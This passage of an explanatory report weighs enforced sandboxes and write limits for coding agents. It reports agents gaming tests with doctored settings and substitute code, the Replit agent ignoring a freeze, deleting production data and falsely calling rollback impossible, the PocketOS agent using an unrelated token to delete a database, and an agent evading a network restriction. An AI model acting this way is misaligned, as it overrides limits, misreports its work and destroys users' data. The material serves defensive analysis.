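Hacking can spread to models that never had this training. The researchers showed other agents ten submissions from one of the hacking models, all for different tasks, and asked them to write their own code. Claude Opus 4.7 then produced confirmed hacks in 84.9% of its submissions, Claude Opus 5 in 17.4% and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. Almost no hacks spread when the examples came from a model that had only read the invented documents or had only trained on the weak grader. Fewer hacks got through when an agent reviewed the code before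 submission, but a separate reviewing agent also rejected some genuine solutions.

Coding agents routinely imitate a project's existing code. If a pull request with doctored test settings reaches the main branch of the billing repository, later agents may make the same change for other tests. A team that finds doctored settings should therefore remove them even if the invoice code being tested is correct.

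## What enforced limits miss and what they cost

A read-only mount on `tests/` stops programs inside the sandbox from changing those files, but programs outside it still can. An agent can also do harm without changing a protected file. Enforcement takes time to set up and sometimes blocks work the user wanted. How much safety a team gets in return depends on which failures it expects.

### Programs outside the boundary

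Anthropic compares six ways of isolating Claude Code:

| Approach | What runs inside the boundary | What the user has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxed Bash tool | Shell commands only | Separate rules for everything else |
| Sandbox runtime (beta) | All of Claude Code | Lists of writable paths and permitted domains |
| Dev container | All of Claude Code | A container definition in the repository |
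| Custom container | All of Claude Code | An image, mounts and network rules |
| Virtual machine | All of Claude Code, with a separate kernel | The machine |
| Cloud session | All of Claude Code, on Anthropic's servers | A subscription and usually a GitHub account |

The sandboxed Bash tool covers the least, because Claude Code's file tools, hooks and MCP servers all run outside it. (An MCP server is a separate program that gives the agent extra tools, such as one that renames a function throughout a project.) The sandbox wouldn't stop an MCP server from rewriting `src/rates.py`, although it would stop `pytest` from doing so. Anthropic says that this sandbox isn't enough on its own for a fully unattended agent.

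The other five approaches cover more programs, but Anthropic warns that an agent can still modify the code under any of them if the project directory is writable.

A limit can also cover one agent in a product but not another. In *Agent cannot edit .replit file however Assistant can*, a thread on the forum of the AI app-building service Replit, a user reports that Replit's Agent got an error when it tried to edit a configuration file. Assistant, another AI tool in the same app, edited the file. According to a reply, the block on Agent was a deliberate safety measure. Anyone relying on the block to keep the file unchanged would have had to know that it didn't cover Assistant.

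Write limits can also miss delayed effects, where an agent writes a file inside the boundary and a program outside it later acts on that file. The code editor Zed doesn't let its built-in agent request write access to `.git` because Git's hooks run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks writes to Git hooks and several settings files in the project's top directory. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, so it also protects repositories that the agent creates during the session. On Linux it lists the blocked files at launch and misses anything created afterwards. Anthropic advises users to review the writable paths after an unattended run and, on Linux, whatever the session created.

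Most sandboxes also allow exceptions, because an agent sometimes has a good reason to act outside them. Claude Code can rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox if the command passes the permission checks, and Zed shows the user which extra privileges the agent requests and why. The limit then depends on whoever answers the request, and approval fatigue makes people's answers less reliable.

### Protecting the code but not what it does

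Suppose `src/rates.py` is read-only and no program can get around that. The agent can still write its own version of the function in `src/invoice.py`, the file it has to edit:

```python
def current_rate():
    return 0.20

def invoice_total(net):
    return net + net * current_rate()
```

Like the hard-coded `net * 1.20`, this passes the invoice test but ignores `tax_rate()`, so customers will still pay 20% if a billing lead later raises the rate to 25%. The agent might add the function without trying to evade anything, for example to avoid an import problem. Being blocked from editing `src/rates.py` could even prompt it to write a substitute.

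A test can check the connection between the two files by changing the rate temporarily:

```python
def test_total_follows_protected_rate(monkeypatch):
    monkeypatch.setattr(rates, "tax_rate", lambda: 0.25)
    assert invoice_total(100.00) == 125.00
```

The middle line makes `tax_rate()` return 0.25 for the length of the test. Code that calls `rates.tax_rate()` gives 125.00 and passes, while the agent's version gives 120.00 and fails. But this test can't detect a wrong value in `tax_rate()` itself, because it replaces that value. Different mistakes need different checks:

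| Change | Read-only `src/rates.py` | Test with an amount of 50.00 | Test with a rate of 25% | Recalculating past invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tax_rate()` returns 20 | Blocks it | Catches it | Misses it | Catches it |
| `src/invoice.py` uses its own rate of 0.20 | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it until the rate changes |
| `src/invoice.py` leaves out tax above 10,000 | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it if a past invoice was that large |

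The last column assumes that the team has old invoices whose totals it knows are right. The team could also add a check to the live system, where the agent can't change it, to hold back any invoice whose tax doesn't match the official rate. That check would work whichever file the mistake was in. It would need exceptions, such as for customers who don't pay tax.

Write limits also can't stop an agent from introducing a security flaw in a file it is allowed to edit. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* cites a benchmark of 105 coding tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 41 open-source projects. The best pairing of agent and model produced code that was both correct and secure in only 23.8% of cases.

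### The Replit and PocketOS databases

The two best-known accidents with coding agents destroyed data, and in both the agent broke written rules. People often cite these accidents as reasons to restrict agents, which raises the question of whether limiting the files the agents could write to would have helped.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a business community for software founders, had been building an app with Replit's agent for nine days when the agent deleted the app's production database. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* reports that the database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 of companies. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) reproduces Lemkin's 18 July post and a reply two days later from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad. Masad confirmed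 that an agent working in development had deleted production data and said this should never have been possible.

The missing control was a separate database for development. SaaStr says it hadn't realised that the app used the same database for testing and live data. Read-only source files would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent changed the data through a database connection. Blocking that connection would have prevented it, but would also have stopped any development work that needed the database. Replit responded by starting to roll out separate databases automatically.

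Replit probably had a file limit by then. According to an undated summary on Plushcap, a site that indexes company blogs, Replit was sandboxing its agent at the operating-system level to keep it from erasing key files. Replit's release notes (2025) suggest this was in May, two months before the loss.

Lemkin's other complaint was that the agent ignored a code freeze, a period when nobody should change the code. SaaStr says the agent kept changing the code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. A file limit that made the project directory read-only would have enforced the freeze, but SaaStr says Replit offered no way to enforce one, and doubts that the planning-only mode Masad announced afterwards would do so either.

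The agent said a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself, according to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025).

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production data on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Jer Crane, describes the loss in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It tried to fix a credential problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but the token also allowed deletions. One request to the hosting company, Railway, removed the production database and the backups stored with it.

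Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He agrees with Crane about the sequence of events but not about the token. Crane says Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab says Railway did offer tokens for a single project or environment, though he concedes that the token creation process made the broadest kind the easiest to choose. Each has a reason to stress the other's mistakes, but their claims are partly compatible, since a token for one environment may still allow every operation there.

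The token was not limited to its purpose, and nothing delayed the deletion. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but its API deleted volumes at once. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), dated a week after the loss, announced the same 48-hour window for API deletions. Railway also had backups elsewhere. Crane at first restored a three-month-old copy, but by 30 April both he and Railway said the data was back, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

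A write limit on the repository wouldn't have prevented this either, because the agent didn't need to change a file, but other rules in the same sandbox might have. If the agent couldn't read the file with the token, it would have had nothing to authenticate with. Blocking Railway's domain would also have stopped the request, but an agent working on a staging environment hosted by Railway may need that domain, and allowing it for staging also allows it for production.

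Crane concludes that the services agents call must enforce the limits, since a system prompt is only advice, and he is right for harm of this kind. He also quotes a long explanation that the agent wrote afterwards, listing the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why it broke them, because a model asked to explain a mistake will produce a plausible account whether or not it matches the cause. The explanation does suggest that the rules were in the agent's context when it broke them.

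### Flaws in the boundary itself

Even a well-placed limit depends on software that can have bugs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, published in July 2026, reviews 39 papers on the layer that carries out an agent's actions. It also uses official records to confirm four vulnerabilities, all since patched. One vulnerability in runc, a program many containers rely on, let a specially prepared container reach the host's files. Another was in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio.

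The other two were in Claude Code. In older versions, a hostile project could run code or send out data once the user opened it, before they had said whether they trusted it.

The review also describes a hacking contest, Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, where researchers demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that relied on a mode without permission checks, so the entrants had to break protections that were switched on. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that an agent had got past a network restriction during training, according to the Press Trust of India.

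Some limits are much easier to get around than others. The review cites a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden shell commands that developers had published on GitHub. Depending on the type of workaround, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists failed to stop at least some commands equivalent to the forbidden ones. The lists match the text of a command, so the result provides little evidence about read-only mounts, which don't depend on how the command is phrased.

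Published success rates for stronger defences are hard to compare. The review finds that papers on isolation and papers on access control don't test their methods against each other on a shared benchmark, and that researchers mostly test against attacks they designed themselves. Yan's (2025) sandbox, for instance, intercepted 100% of high-risk commands in Yan's own evaluation. None of the papers on enforcement study what happens when the policy is wrong, although users can easily protect the wrong path or pick a rule that never applies.

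The review's most relevant finding for everyday use is that none of the access-control papers addresses overeager actions. An access-control system checks whether the agent has permission for an action, and an overeager agent often has it. In the billing repository, the agent has permission to edit `src/invoice.py`, so a permission check would approve an unrequested rewrite of the whole file.

The review has a single author, who reports the papers' results without repeating the experiments. Eight of its 17 categories contain only one paper, and the author says this may reflect an incomplete search.

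### What enforcement costs

Enforced limits block legitimate work because nobody can list in advance every file a task will need. Replit's block on its configuration file also stops Agent from making changes the user has asked for. In the AgentBouncer experiments, fixed rules on tool calls lowered the share of tasks the agent solved by about eight percentage points, even when there was no attack. Those rules were unusually strict, so a team that blocks writes only to `tests/` and `src/rates.py` should see a smaller drop.

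Set-up takes effort too, especially for the approaches that cover the most. To run Claude Code in Anthropic's sandbox runtime, the user has to allow writes to the project, Claude Code's settings and a temporary directory, and allow access to the domains Claude Code needs. On Linux, the user also has to install three programs and create the settings paths before the first launch. If the default settings file is missing, the runtime still starts, but with very narrow permissions, so Anthropic warns users not to treat a start without errors as proof that their settings loaded.

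The Bash sandbox is the only isolation approach that Claude Code can enforce by itself, and it covers the fewest programs. An organisation that wants to make everyone use a container or virtual machine needs separate software to control what employees can install and run.

Pirch and colleagues argue that users shouldn't need expert knowledge to be safe. In their tests of four general-purpose agents, they mostly kept the recommended settings because typical users would. They also expect users to grant more access than a task needs, as people do with phone apps.

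OpenAI's own practice shows how an expert company handles these drawbacks. In *Running Codex safely at OpenAI*, OpenAI (2026) says that its administrators require employees to run Codex in read-only or workspace-write mode, not the unrestricted mode, and that employees can't override this. The network policy allows expected domains, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Much of the rest of the set-up is meant to reduce interruptions. A second agent can approve low-risk requests to cross the boundary, and riskier ones if the user has given enough authority. Some routine commands, such as viewing a pull request, run outside the sandbox without approval. The sample configuration also makes all of `~/development` writable. If a developer keeps every project there, an agent working on one could change the source code of all the others.

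That choice makes sense if the main worries are stolen credentials and damage to the rest of the computer. It does little for someone who wants to protect `tax_rate()`. OpenAI logs how often its network sandbox blocks or prompts and uses the logs to find settings that need adjusting, but it hasn't published the rates. They would be some of the best evidence available on how much enforcement disrupts ordinary work.

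Users who find a limit annoying may widen it or switch it off, so a stricter limit can prevent fewer forbidden writes than a looser one. Suppose a strict sandbox stops 95% of forbidden writes when it is on, but developers leave it on in only 60% of sessions, while a looser sandbox stops 80% and stays on in 95% of sessions. If the risk is the same in every session, the strict sandbox stops $0.95 \times 0.60 = 57\%$ of forbidden writes and the looser one stops $0.80 \times 0.95 = 76\%$. These numbers are invented. The real comparison is probably worse for the strict sandbox, because people are most likely to switch it off for tasks that need wide access, when a mistake can do the most damage.

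### The accidents that a partial limit prevents

The case for enforced limits is still strong despite these gaps. A formatter running inside a sandbox can't rewrite a read-only `src/rates.py`, no matter how the agent phrased the command or what it misunderstood. This prevents that kind of accident without anyone having to notice it. The alternative is often an instruction, which Zed says is enough much of the time but isn't a guarantee and does very little against prompt injection.

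File limits can prevent some of the kinds of disasters that have been reported. Crane mentions a Cursor user who asked for help finding duplicate articles and lost a dissertation, applications and the operating system. If that account is accurate, a sandbox that confined writes to the articles folder would have prevented most of the damage.

Pirch and colleagues provide the clearest evidence for partial protection, although they didn't test coding agents. They ran 16 attacks against each agent in a virtual machine, restored the machine to a clean state before each run, and used a monitor in the kernel to see whether the attack had worked. They counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Five of the attacks tested sandboxing:

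| Agent | Successful attacks on the sandbox | Successful attacks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, no sandbox by default | 5 of 5 | 11 of 11 |
| IronClaw | 1 of 5 | 6 of 11 |
| Nanobot, with its optional sandbox on | 0 of 5 | 7 of 11 |
| NemoClaw | 1 of 5 | 10 of 11 |

(Four of the attacks in IronClaw's last column and one in Nanobot's didn't apply to those agents.) The three agents with sandboxes blocked nearly all the attacks that a sandbox should block, though each had serious weaknesses elsewhere. The agents differ in other ways too, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the sandbox. But it fits the defenders' argument that an incomplete limit can be worth having, as long as the user knows what it leaves out.

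### Measuring whether a limit is worth its cost

The review suggests starting with the recorded runs in which Qu and colleagues caught agents overstepping, and counting how many of those actions an access-control system would have refused. One system to test is PORTICO, which withdraws an agent's permissions as soon as it finishes the subtask that needed them. Replaying old runs would take little effort, but it can't show what the agent would have done after a refusal. The agent might have stopped, asked the user or written a substitute for `tax_rate()` in another file.

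Only new runs can answer that. A trial could assign the same realistic tasks at random to agents with written limits only, deny rules, a sandbox around shell commands, or a sandbox around the whole agent, with and without checks on the finished change. It would need to record more than forbidden writes:

- wrong behaviour that reached the main branch without a forbidden write;
- damage outside the repository;
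- correct tasks completed, and correct tasks that the limit blocked;
- the time people spent on set-up, approvals and repairs;
- how often people widened the limit or turned it off.

The last two require real developers working over weeks, because a script simulating the user doesn't get tired of prompts. The trial would also need slightly more than 1,000 independent tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in serious accidents from 1% of tasks to 0.1%.

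A team could then compare the benefit with the cost directly. If a limit lowers the chance of an accident from $p_0$ to $p_1$, and an accident takes $L$ hours to repair, the limit saves time when

$$(p_0 - p_1) \times L > c$$

where $c$ is the time the limit costs per task, including its share of the set-up. With a drop from 1% to 0.1% and eight hours of repairs, the limit saves an average of about four minutes per task. A deny rule that takes five minutes to write and applies to hundreds of tasks easily meets that standard, but a sandbox that interrupts every task for ten minutes doesn't. For code like `tax_rate()`, where one wrong edit could mean correcting thousands of invoices, $L$ is much larger and so is the amount of inconvenience worth accepting.
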